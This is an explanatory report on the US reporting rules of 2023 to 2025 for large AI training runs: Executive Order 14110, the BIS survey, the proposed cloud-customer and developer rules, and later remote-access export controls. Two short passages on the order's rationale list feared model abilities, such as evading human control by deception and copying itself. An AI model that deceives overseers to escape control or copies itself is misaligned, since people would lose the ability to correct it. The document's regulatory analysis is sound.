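# US reporting rules for cloud customers training large AI models

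## What were the reporting rules for?

Between October 2023 and January 2025 the United States government tried to collect reports on the computing power behind the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Joe Biden started the effort by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 he told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from the companies that develop such models, from the owners of the largest computing clusters, and from cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models on rented American machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to leading AI developers in January 2024 and proposed two rules that year. Neither rule was final when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

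### Training runs and the machines behind them

The behavior of a large AI model depends on billions of adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters. Developers train the model by feeding it large amounts of text or other data, measuring how far its output falls from the target, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. In its proposed rule for developers and cluster owners, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), BIS defined a training run broadly as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes both the long first phase, when the model learns from raw data, and later fine-tuning, when human ratings, for example, steer its answers.

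The government measured the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, so the most common step in training, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, counts as two. Training the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Biden's order set the provisional reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations, about 318 times as many.

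The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the kind it was aimed at, suggests why it counted operations when the worry was about what a model can do. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. No one can test a model for these abilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate the operations needed to train it from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. The count is a rough proxy for danger, because it measures what goes into a model and is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Morrison Foerster's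 lawyers noted that the order's numerical test for developers does not mention the dual-use definition, and guessed that any model above the threshold would necessarily meet it.

A run of that size needs a computing cluster, which is many chips joined by fast networking so that they can work on one task. The law firm estimates that a cluster at the order's provisional threshold would hold around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few organizations can afford to buy and house that many, and a developer that needs them for a few months has little reason to try, so many developers rent. They usually rent infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider owns and maintains the hardware and the customer runs its own software on the processing, storage and networking it rents. The legal definition of IaaS, in the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), covers everything from a slice of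 one shared machine to whole machines reserved for a single customer, and it includes free trials. Some customers rent capacity to resell it, and a foreign person who does this is a foreign reseller.

### What an order, a proposal and a final rule can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president, mainly to government officials. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and Morrison Foerster questioned from the start whether the demands on AI developers had such a basis.

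A proposed rule is a draft that an agency publishes for public comment, and it binds nobody. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), listed civil and criminal penalties, but only for breaches of the rule "if finalized". A final rule, which the agency issues after considering the comments, has the force of law from its effective date. An agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS used one in November 2026 for chips whose computing power foreign data centers rent out. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that the rule was due to take effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

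The January 2024 survey fits none of these categories. BIS could compel answers without writing a new rule because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president obtain information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The survey was the only part of the program that companies had to answer.

Biden's order also treated the groups differently. Within 90 days, Commerce had to require reports from developers and cluster owners, but only had to propose regulations for cloud providers. It had 180 days to propose the identity checks that foreign resellers would carry out. The 90 days ran out on Sunday, 28 January 2024. BIS issued its survey on Friday, 26 January, and published the cloud proposal on Monday, 29 January.

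### The three duties in section 4.2

Under section 4.2(a)(i), companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to, would have to report their training plans, who holds the finished weights, and how the weights are protected. They would also have to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) covers large computing clusters. Anyone who acquires, builds or possesses one, including a private individual, would have to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model.

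Sections 4.2(c) and (d) cover cloud providers. Providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person did business with them to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. They would also have to pass on similar reports from their foreign resellers and make sure those resellers verified their customers' identities.

Developers and cluster owners would report on their own activities, while cloud providers would report on their customers. Google and Microsoft train models, own clusters and rent clusters out, so either could have had to file all three kinds of report.

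Cloud providers would have had to report only on dealings with a "foreign person", which the order defined, following White House Executive Order 13984, as anyone who is not a United States person. United States persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under American law, and any person located in the country. The duty therefore would not have covered a foreign student in Boston who rented servers, or an American start-up that trained a very large model on a rented cluster. If the start-up's run passed the threshold, the start-up itself would have had to report it under the developers' duty.

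The confusion probably comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to collect basic data from every customer (name, address, means of payment, contact details, internet addresses) because they could not otherwise tell foreign customers from American ones. But providers would have verified the identity only of foreign account holders and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who control a customer or own at least a quarter of it. Their reports to Commerce on training runs would have covered only foreign persons.

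### An order about hackers

The restriction to foreigners is older than the concern with AI. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, under a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dated from April 2015. The order deals with attackers who rent an American server, use it to steal data or probe a power grid, and move to another server before investigators can serve legal papers on the provider. By then the evidence is often gone. Foreign resellers make this easier because they may keep no record of who their customers are. The order does not mention AI.

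O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, claimed that abuse of rented American servers had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years. He named two, the intrusions at the security company FireEye and the software company SolarWinds, but gave no figures. Without them, it is hard to believe that every incident involved such abuse, but the problem was real enough that the next administration kept the order.

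Under Trump's order, cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Commerce could also impose "special measures", which means barring or restricting accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in particular countries. The order gave Commerce 180 days, until July 2021, to propose the rules. Commerce published an advance notice, a request for views before any drafting, on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. It did not propose the rules until more than two years later, and by then Biden had added AI to them.

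Biden did so by extending the old emergency. Section 4.2(c) of his order opens with a finding that the fight against foreign hackers needs further steps, and the reports on training runs are among them. In a letter to Congress on the day he signed, reproduced in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the cloud provisions added record-keeping and reporting on foreign users of American cloud services in response to "malicious cyber-enabled activities". This explains why the cloud duty covers only large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". On paper, a foreign customer's model mattered for its use to hackers, while an American developer's model also mattered for weapons and loss of human control. It is doubtful how much that difference would have mattered in practice,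 because the provisional test for both was the same number of operations.

### What the government hoped to learn

BIS justified the developer and cluster reports mostly on defense grounds, and much of its proposal concerns the supply of AI models rather than safety. It wrote in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or owned the hardware to do it, in order to judge whether to stimulate development. The Defense Production Act all but required this argument, because its powers exist for national defense.

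Safety mattered for defense too, because a model that behaves unpredictably is of little use in a weapon or a warship. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore wanted to know how developers had tested their models and how well they protected them against theft and sabotage. It also wanted the results of tests for whether a model could make biological weapons easier to produce, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. In its public announcement, BIS called the information vital for ensuring that the technology is safe and reliable, can withstand cyberattacks, and carries limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors.

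The cloud proposal had the narrower purpose of identifying who was renting American computing power. Foreign attackers might rent it to train models that would help them attack, and officials had no way of knowing who the renters were.

Section 4.2 required reports but did not make developers or foreign customers get the government's permission before a training run. If Commerce had learned that a dangerous model was being trained, it would have gained no new power to stop the training. The closest thing to such a power was the special measures of 2021, which BIS included in the cloud proposal. They allowed Commerce to cut foreign customers off from American cloud services, but only after a finding about cyberattacks, and the size of a training run was not grounds for such a finding.

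### Timeline, January 2021 to November 2026

The entries from 2025 onward mostly concern export controls, the licensing rules for goods and technology that leave the country. They are relevant because the same question came back as one about "remote access", which generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

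- **19 January 2021:** Trump signs Executive Order 13984 on foreign customers of American cloud providers.
- **24 September 2021:** Commerce asks for comments on how to carry it out.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS issues its mandatory survey to AI developers.
- **29 January 2024:** BIS publishes the cloud customer rule as a proposal, with comments due by 29 April.
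- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes the developer and cluster rule as a proposal, with comments due by 11 October.
- **13 January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era expansion of export controls on advanced chips, takes effect, with 120 days' grace after publication for most duties, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).
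- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, as the White House (2025) later recorded.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts.
- **January 2026:** BIS sets conditions in the Federal Register for certain chip exports to China; buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
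- **31 May 2026:** BIS issues guidance that advanced chips need a license when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere.
- **15 November 2026:** BIS announces the remote access rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect on publication, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

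## What would cloud providers have had to report about foreign customers?

The cloud customer rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed on 29 January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer used the servers for, and to tell the Department of Commerce each year how they did so. Providers would also have had to file a report each time a foreign customer arranged to train a large AI model. Most of the rule covers the identity checks. The AI reports take up a single section, which requires many of the same customer details.

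### Who and what the rule covered

Any United States person offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have counted as a US provider, including foreign branches of American companies and American resellers of a larger provider's capacity. BIS decided, as commenters had urged in 2021, that a provider's foreign subsidiaries would not count. An American company's Frankfurt branch would therefore have had to check its customers, but its German subsidiary would not. If the subsidiary sold capacity from an account with its parent, it would arguably have come under the rule as a foreign reseller, but BIS did not discuss that case.

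BIS kept the 2021 order's broad definition of covered products and added some examples. It wrote that the rule would cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, proxy services, which relay a user's traffic, and services that translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. The rule would not cover companies that only register domain names. The examples are hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires that the customer be able to run software of its own choosing, because a customer of an address-translation service normally runs no software on it. This makes little difference for AI training, since a customer who rents processors and runs its own training software meets the definition however it is interpreted.

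The rule defined a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to open or keep an account, and a foreign customer as one who is not a United States person. Providers would also have had to check the beneficial owners of corporate customers. An American company with one foreign owner holding 25 percent would still have been covered, because the rule exempted an account only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

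### The Customer Identification Program

Each provider would have written its own Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for finding out who its foreign customers are. BIS also called this a know-your-customer program, a term from banking. Providers could have fitted the program to their size, products and risks, and an American reseller could have adopted its supplier's program by agreement.

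Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have collected:

- the full legal or business name, with any other names the business uses;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
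- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each access.

BIS wrote in the preamble, the explanatory part of the notice, that providers would collect basic data of this kind from all customers. But the regulatory text, which would have been the binding part, requires the list only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Providers would decide what to ask everyone else to determine who is American.

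The list also omits the customer's national identification number, which Executive Order 13984 had called for. BIS dropped it after the 2021 comments, judging that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to verify identity.

Providers could verify customers through documents, by other methods, or both, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" that they knew the customer's true identity. For failed verifications, the program had to specify when to refuse or close an account and how an honest customer could correct the problem. The draft required providers to verify customers before opening an account, but also to set the terms for using an account while verification was still going on. BIS asked commenters whether to allow any access before verification.

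Providers would have kept these records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account. The individual files would mostly have stayed with the provider, available to investigators on request.

### What Commerce would have received each year

Each provider would have had to send Commerce a certification form describing how it verified identities and detected malicious activity. The provider would also have had to give its number of customers, list all its foreign resellers, and report how many foreign accounts it had not managed to verify, with the date on which it would close each one if verification kept failing. It would have had to renew the form every year and report important changes in between. A new provider would have had to file before opening its first foreign account.

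In the form's two items on AI, the provider would have explained its procedures for identifying when a foreign person trains a covered model and described the tools it used to detect such training runs. These items are the closest the rule comes to requiring providers to watch for training runs, which it does not do outright. A provider with no such tools would have had to tell Commerce so every year.

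Commerce could demand a copy of any provider's or foreign reseller's identification program within ten calendar days, and could then order the provider to fix its shortcomings. It could also carry out compliance assessments and ask for audits. After an assessment, it could recommend measures to reduce the risk that foreigners would use the provider's servers for malicious cyber activity or to train a covered model. BIS listed failure to follow such a recommendation among its grounds for judging a provider risky. Commerce could also open a review under its existing rules on technology supply chains, which let it prohibit some transactions. These powers would have given Commerce some leverage over a foreign training run through the provider, but BIS did not say what would make a run worrying enough to use them.

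### The exemption

A provider could have avoided the identity program and its certifications by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it already followed good security practice. To do so, it would have needed what BIS called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, approved by its board or a senior manager. The provider would have had to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or odd account activity, watch for them, and respond, for example by suspending the account or calling the police.

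In deciding whether to exempt a provider, the Secretary would also have considered whether it shared threat data through an industry consortium and whether it voluntarily gave evidence to investigators. The Secretary would first have consulted the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and could have revoked an exemption at any time.

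Exempt providers would still have had to file the AI reports. If a foreign customer trained a covered model, the provider would have had to report the customer's name, owners, payment details and internet addresses. It would therefore have needed much the same data on its largest foreign customers as a provider with no exemption.

### Cutting off a country or a person

The 2021 order would have let Commerce go further through two "special measures", which restricted accounts by country or by person. To restrict a country, Commerce needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of foreign persons there were selling American cloud services that attackers used, or were obtaining such services for their own attacks. To restrict a particular foreign person, it needed reasonable grounds to find a pattern of doing either. A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, called the measures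 roughly analogous to Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign banks and countries that it considers money-laundering concerns.

Commerce would have weighed how much a country was a source of attacks and whether it had a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence in criminal cases. For a person, it would have considered how much of the person's business was legitimate and whether a milder measure would be enough. In both cases, it would have had to consider whether the measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

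BIS was inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In the preamble, it said 30 days after publication. Under the regulatory text, a measure would apply as soon as the Secretary issued the determination, but providers would have 180 days to comply. Trump's order also had a 180-day delay, but that delay ran from the issue of the final regulations, so BIS seems to have turned a one-time grace period into one that would apply to every measure.

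A determination lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it, so if providers could wait 180 days to apply a measure, it would have been in effect for only about 185 days without an extension. A measure that came with half a year's warning would have been useless against an attacker who changes servers quickly, but it might still have worked against a reseller with a business to lose.

### Which models would have triggered a report

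The AI duty would have applied to large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", a phrase from Biden's order that BIS defined in the rule. A model meets the definition if it has either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or "technical parameters of concern", and also has capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. BIS's examples include finding software flaws, choosing targets, flooding a network with traffic until it fails, tricking people into giving up their passwords, and generating disinformation.

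The list of capabilities excludes few large language models, since most can write a convincing fraudulent email, which is enough to aid a cyberattack. In practice, the technical conditions would have determined which models counted, but BIS did not set them. It wrote that Commerce would later publish them in the Federal Register as binding interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed. The conditions "may include" a minimum amount of computing power used in the first phase of training, but the rule gives no number. BIS would probably have started from the provisional number in Biden's order, since it referred in passing to that order's criteria.

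Leaving the conditions out of the proposed definition made sense, since any fixed number would quickly become outdated. But the conditions would decide who had to report, and without them a provider asked to comment in 2024 could not know how many of its foreign customers the final rule would cover. BIS invited comments on the process for setting and revising the conditions, but did not promise a comment period on the conditions themselves.

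A model that meets the published conditions "shall be considered" covered, but the definition is not limited to such models. A provider could reasonably have wondered whether it had to report a model with "technical parameters of concern", a phrase BIS never defined, even before Commerce had published any conditions.

### What it meant to know

A provider would have had to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. BIS took its broad definition of that word from the Export Administration Regulations, its rules on exports of sensitive goods and technology. Under that definition, a company knows something if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or if it is aware of "a high probability" that it exists or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

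BIS has since shown that it will rely on the wider part of the definition. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on New York University's Compliance & Enforcement blog, describes a $140 million resolution that the Justice Department and BIS announced on 28 July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software. The BIS part of the settlement, over exports to China, was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness that something was highly probable, as well as what it actually knew. The standard targets willful blindness, according to the post, and has been in the export rules since 1996. The settlement concerned exports and came when Biden's order was no longer in force, so it is only indirect evidence of how BIS would have treated cloud providers.

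The standard would have made it risky for a provider not to ask what customers were using its chips for. If a foreign company rented tens of thousands of AI chips for three months to train a covered model, and the provider's sales staff deliberately avoided finding out why, BIS could have argued that the provider knew. It is less clear how much a provider can learn without the customer's help. BIS also blurred the standard in the preamble, where it wrote that failing to report would be a violation when a provider "knows or should know" of the transaction. "Should know" is ordinarily a lower bar, because it can cover a company that suspected nothing but ought to have.

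### From the contract to Commerce

BIS illustrated the duty with four examples. In the first, Corporation A, a foreign company, signs an agreement to train a model on the servers of Corporation B, an American provider. The planned model meets the technical conditions, so this is a covered transaction.

If A was a new customer, B would already have had to verify A's identity. B would then have had 15 calendar days from signing, until 18 March, to file the AI report, even if training was months away. The 15 days might even have started before signing, because BIS defined a transaction as any transfer of value "whether proposed or completed". Read literally, that definition covers A's proposal.

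B's report would have had two parts. The first covers A: its names, addresses, ultimate beneficial owner, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and the places from which the training request came. B would have had most of this on file. The second part covers the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
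- the policies for storing the finished model's weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any security breach in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

B would have had to certify that all of it was "true, correct, and complete", which is a lot to ask for the last two items. The text does not specify whose security practices it means, but the weights would normally belong to A, so the natural reading is that B had to vouch for A's record of break-ins. B could only have learned this from A. In the preamble, BIS described a much shorter report, covering the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, which B could have completed largely from its own files. BIS asked what else, if anything, it should require.

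Under either version, Commerce would have learned who was training a large model, when, and roughly how large it was. Providers would not have had to report the model's purpose or its performance on tests of hacking ability, so officials worried about cyberattacks would have had to work these out themselves or ask.

After a provider's first report, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have requested more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have had 15 calendar days to answer. A provider that learned its report had been wrong when filed would have had 15 days to correct it. This duty would not have covered a report that was accurate when filed and later became outdated. For example, if the customer later decided to make its training run three times as long, the provider would not have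 had to tell Commerce unless asked.

The other three examples cover less obvious arrangements. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud service. If the American company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model, it must report the investment. In another, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the model does not at first meet the technical conditions. If changes in the training or new insight into the model's abilities later give the company reason to believe that the model will meet those conditions, the deal becomes a covered transaction.

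In the last example, the training runs on machines in a data center that belongs to a third company. The company that does the training has to report, and the example includes no duty for the data center's owner. The last two examples fit the rest of the rule loosely because they concern companies that train models for customers, while the rule's definition of a provider is about renting out computing power on which customers run their own software.

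### When the customer rents from a foreign reseller

If Corporation A had instead rented B's servers through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had to report to B within 15 calendar days, by 18 March, and B would have had to file that report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, by 2 April.

| Event | Who files, and with whom | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Covered transaction with the provider | Provider, with Commerce | 15 from the transaction or from learning of it |
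| Covered transaction with a foreign reseller | Reseller, with the provider | 15 from the transaction or from learning of it |
| The same transaction | Provider, with Commerce | 30 from the transaction |
| Commerce asks for more information | Provider, with Commerce | 15 from receiving the request |
| Provider learns that a report was wrong when filed | Provider, with Commerce | 15 from learning of the error |

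The reseller's 15 days could run from the day it learned of the training run, but B's 30 days always ran from the transaction. If the reseller learned on 1 May that A had been training a model since March, it would have had until 16 May to tell B, more than six weeks after B's own deadline. BIS would presumably have fixed this in a final rule.

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the government would have had no direct way to enforce these duties against foreign resellers. Enforcement would have fallen to American providers, which could have sold to foreign resellers only if they made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the resellers reported covered training runs. A provider that found evidence of a reseller failing to report would have had to notify the reseller and ask for proof of compliance or a remedy. If the failure continued, the provider would have had to suspend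 service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

Resellers would have needed a written program for checking customers' identities that met the same core standards as the provider's own. If a provider had evidence that a reseller had no such program, or was making no honest effort to keep attackers out, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

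### Penalties and the cost estimate

The rule was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, and used that law's penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. On a $50 million training contract, a missed report could have cost the provider up to $100 million. Willful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties.

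BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies sell cloud infrastructure. The low figure is based on a core group of 25 providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although BIS conceded that most probably do not resell cloud services. The high figure works out to about $93,000 per company, roughly 84 percent of it for running and updating the identity program.

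Even the high figure probably understates the cost for the largest providers. BIS assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, but it also observed that four large providers dominate the market. A thousand seems far too few for any of the four. The estimate also counts only staff time, leaving out verification software, secure storage, and the foreign resellers' own costs.

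BIS estimated that an AI report would take 20 minutes on average, the same as checking and recording one customer's identity. That might be enough for the short report described in the preamble, but it is hard to believe for a report that includes another company's security record over four years. BIS did not estimate how many AI reports it would receive, which it could hardly have done without the technical conditions.

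BIS made an arithmetic error in estimating the government's own costs. It assumed 500 notifications a year, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000, but the notice gives $409,200. BIS said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

### What BIS had still to decide

Besides the technical conditions, BIS asked which "red flags", if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. A provider could have checked each large order against a published list of red flags. Without one, it would have had to judge for itself when a suspicion became a high probability, and faced the penalties if BIS later disagreed.

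BIS was also undecided about how closely to supervise the identity programs. It asked whether it should review and approve every program and whether to require audits. It also asked what counts as "substantial control" of a company, one of the two tests for a beneficial owner.

BIS also left the starting date open. It expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule and said it would consider an adjustment period for some provisions, but did not say whether the AI reports would start sooner than the rest. Even if BIS had issued the final rule the day after comments closed on 29 April 2024, providers that used the full year would have started complying in the spring of 2025, about three months after Trump revoked the order that called for the AI reports.

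## What would AI developers and cluster owners have had to report?

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Three days later it published the cloud customer rule, which never became binding. The developer and cluster rule, which BIS proposed that September, would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports.

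### The January 2024 survey

When BIS proposed the rule in the Federal Register, it said it had sent the survey to companies it had "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". In May 2024, Thea Rozman-Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, described a wider group to a House subcommittee, which included providers of computing clusters as well as developers of the most advanced models (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet published three days after the survey went out, also described a duty to report large clusters. It is still unclear whether BIS sent the survey to any company that owned a cluster but trained no models.

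Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at an event of Stanford's Hoover Institution on the day it went out, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). She said companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. The order also called for reports "on an ongoing basis". But a later proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked companies that had completed the survey for any changes "since the survey", which suggests that nobody had been required to send updates in the meantime. In its September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called it a "pilot survey".

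None of these official accounts reproduces the survey's questions. BIS wrote that the survey collected information "responsive to" section 4.2(a) of the order, which sets out the duties of developers and cluster owners. Rozman-Kendler testified that the survey asked developers how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure.

Developers' answers about red-team tests must have been hard to compare. The order told developers to report results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, but NIST had until July 2024 to write it. Until then, developers had to report whatever tests they had run for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had committed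 to categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. A developer that had asked its model a few dozen questions about pathogens and one that had hired virologists for a month could both have answered truthfully.

### Who answered, and what became of the answers

At least some companies answered, since BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey", but it did not name or count them. A January 2024 news report, republished as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants*, named OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the companies that the new requirement would affect, but this does not establish that they received or returned the survey. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) kept a public tracker of the order's tasks. The White House called the reporting requirement implemented, but the researchers marked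 it "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. They had found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May 2024.

That July, Holmes (2024, *AI disclosures*) filed a public records request for whatever companies had sent Commerce under section 4.2. He named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, guessing that they might have reported. The request went to NIST, although BIS had run the survey. The posted correspondence includes a reply from NIST but no company reports. BIS would probably have refused too, because the DPA restricts disclosure of such answers.

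Outside lawyers were also slow to learn what Commerce had done. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, which they wrote after the September proposal, concludes that the White House's January statement "now appears" to have referred to a survey.

Rozman-Kendler gave the fullest official account of how Commerce planned to use the answers. She testified that they would inform safety and security standards for the most advanced models, and that such standards would encourage the use of AI in critical infrastructure and defense. In the same testimony, she listed the survey among the department's unfinished work. She also reported results from other surveys, including a 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics that led to Senate hearings and to changes in how the government buys and tests parts. Neither her testimony nor the September proposal contains a finding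 from the AI survey.

### Who would have been covered

BIS proposed to add the developer and cluster rule to Part 702, its regulations for industrial surveys. The rule would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant essentially the same people and organizations as "United States person" in the cloud customer rule. BIS defined a company to include universities, research centers and any other organized group, whether or not it is for profit.

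A foreign company that rented servers in Virginia would not have been a covered U.S. person, so Commerce would have learned of its training run from the cloud provider, under the cloud customer rule. The foreign company's American subsidiary would have reported its own runs. Neither proposal clearly covered a model that an American developer's foreign subsidiary trained on its own machines abroad.

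A covered U.S. person would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a computing cluster above set limits on speed and networking.

The first item covers any AI model. BIS said in the preamble that it meant the rule for dual-use foundation models, but a company training a weather model of that size would have had to notify BIS too. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

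The second item is narrower in one respect than Biden's order, which told Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquires, develops or *possesses* a large cluster. BIS used "possess" in the preamble, but in the regulatory text it wrote "coming into possession of", which describes an event. Read literally, the text would not have required a company to report a cluster that it had finished building before the rule took effect and did not expand. BIS probably did not intend this, since it wrote elsewhere that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to report.

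### The quarterly notice and what followed it

Each covered person with something to report would have emailed BIS a notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing activities planned for the following six months. The notice could have been short, because BIS would then have sent the company a set of questions to get the details.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of reportable activities | Company | Every quarter |
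| Detailed questions | BIS | No deadline |
| Answers | Company | 30 calendar days from receiving the questions |
| Revision of an incomplete notice or answer | Company | 14 calendar days from BIS's request, repeated until complete |
| Clarification of an answer | Company | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
| Affirmation that there is nothing to report | Company | Every quarter, up to seven times |

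Only the 7-day deadline for clarifications came with a right to ask for more time. This seems backwards, because a company is more likely to need an extension for its first full set of answers.

A company whose reportable activity had stopped would have emailed BIS an affirmation each quarter for seven quarters after its last notice, confirming that it had no reportable activity. It could then have stopped writing until it had something new to report. In the preamble, BIS described the affirmation differently, as a statement that nothing had changed since the last report. The difference would have mattered for a company in the middle of a year-long training run that was going to plan. Under the preamble, it could have simply notified BIS that nothing had changed, but under the regulatory text it still had an activity to report, and BIS would have sent it questions.

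Similarly, BIS wrote in the preamble that companies that had answered the January survey would have to send quarterly updates, and Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* gives the same reading. But the regulatory text does not mention the survey. The seven affirmations begin only after a company has sent a notice, so a survey respondent with no current or planned activity would not have had to report anything to BIS.

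### The four subjects of questioning

BIS's questions would have had to address four subjects:

1. Activities, current or planned, to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owns and who possesses the weights of such models, and how the company protects them.
3. The results of red-team tests on any model already developed, and what the company has done in response, such as changes to the model that make it perform better on the tests.
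4. Other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

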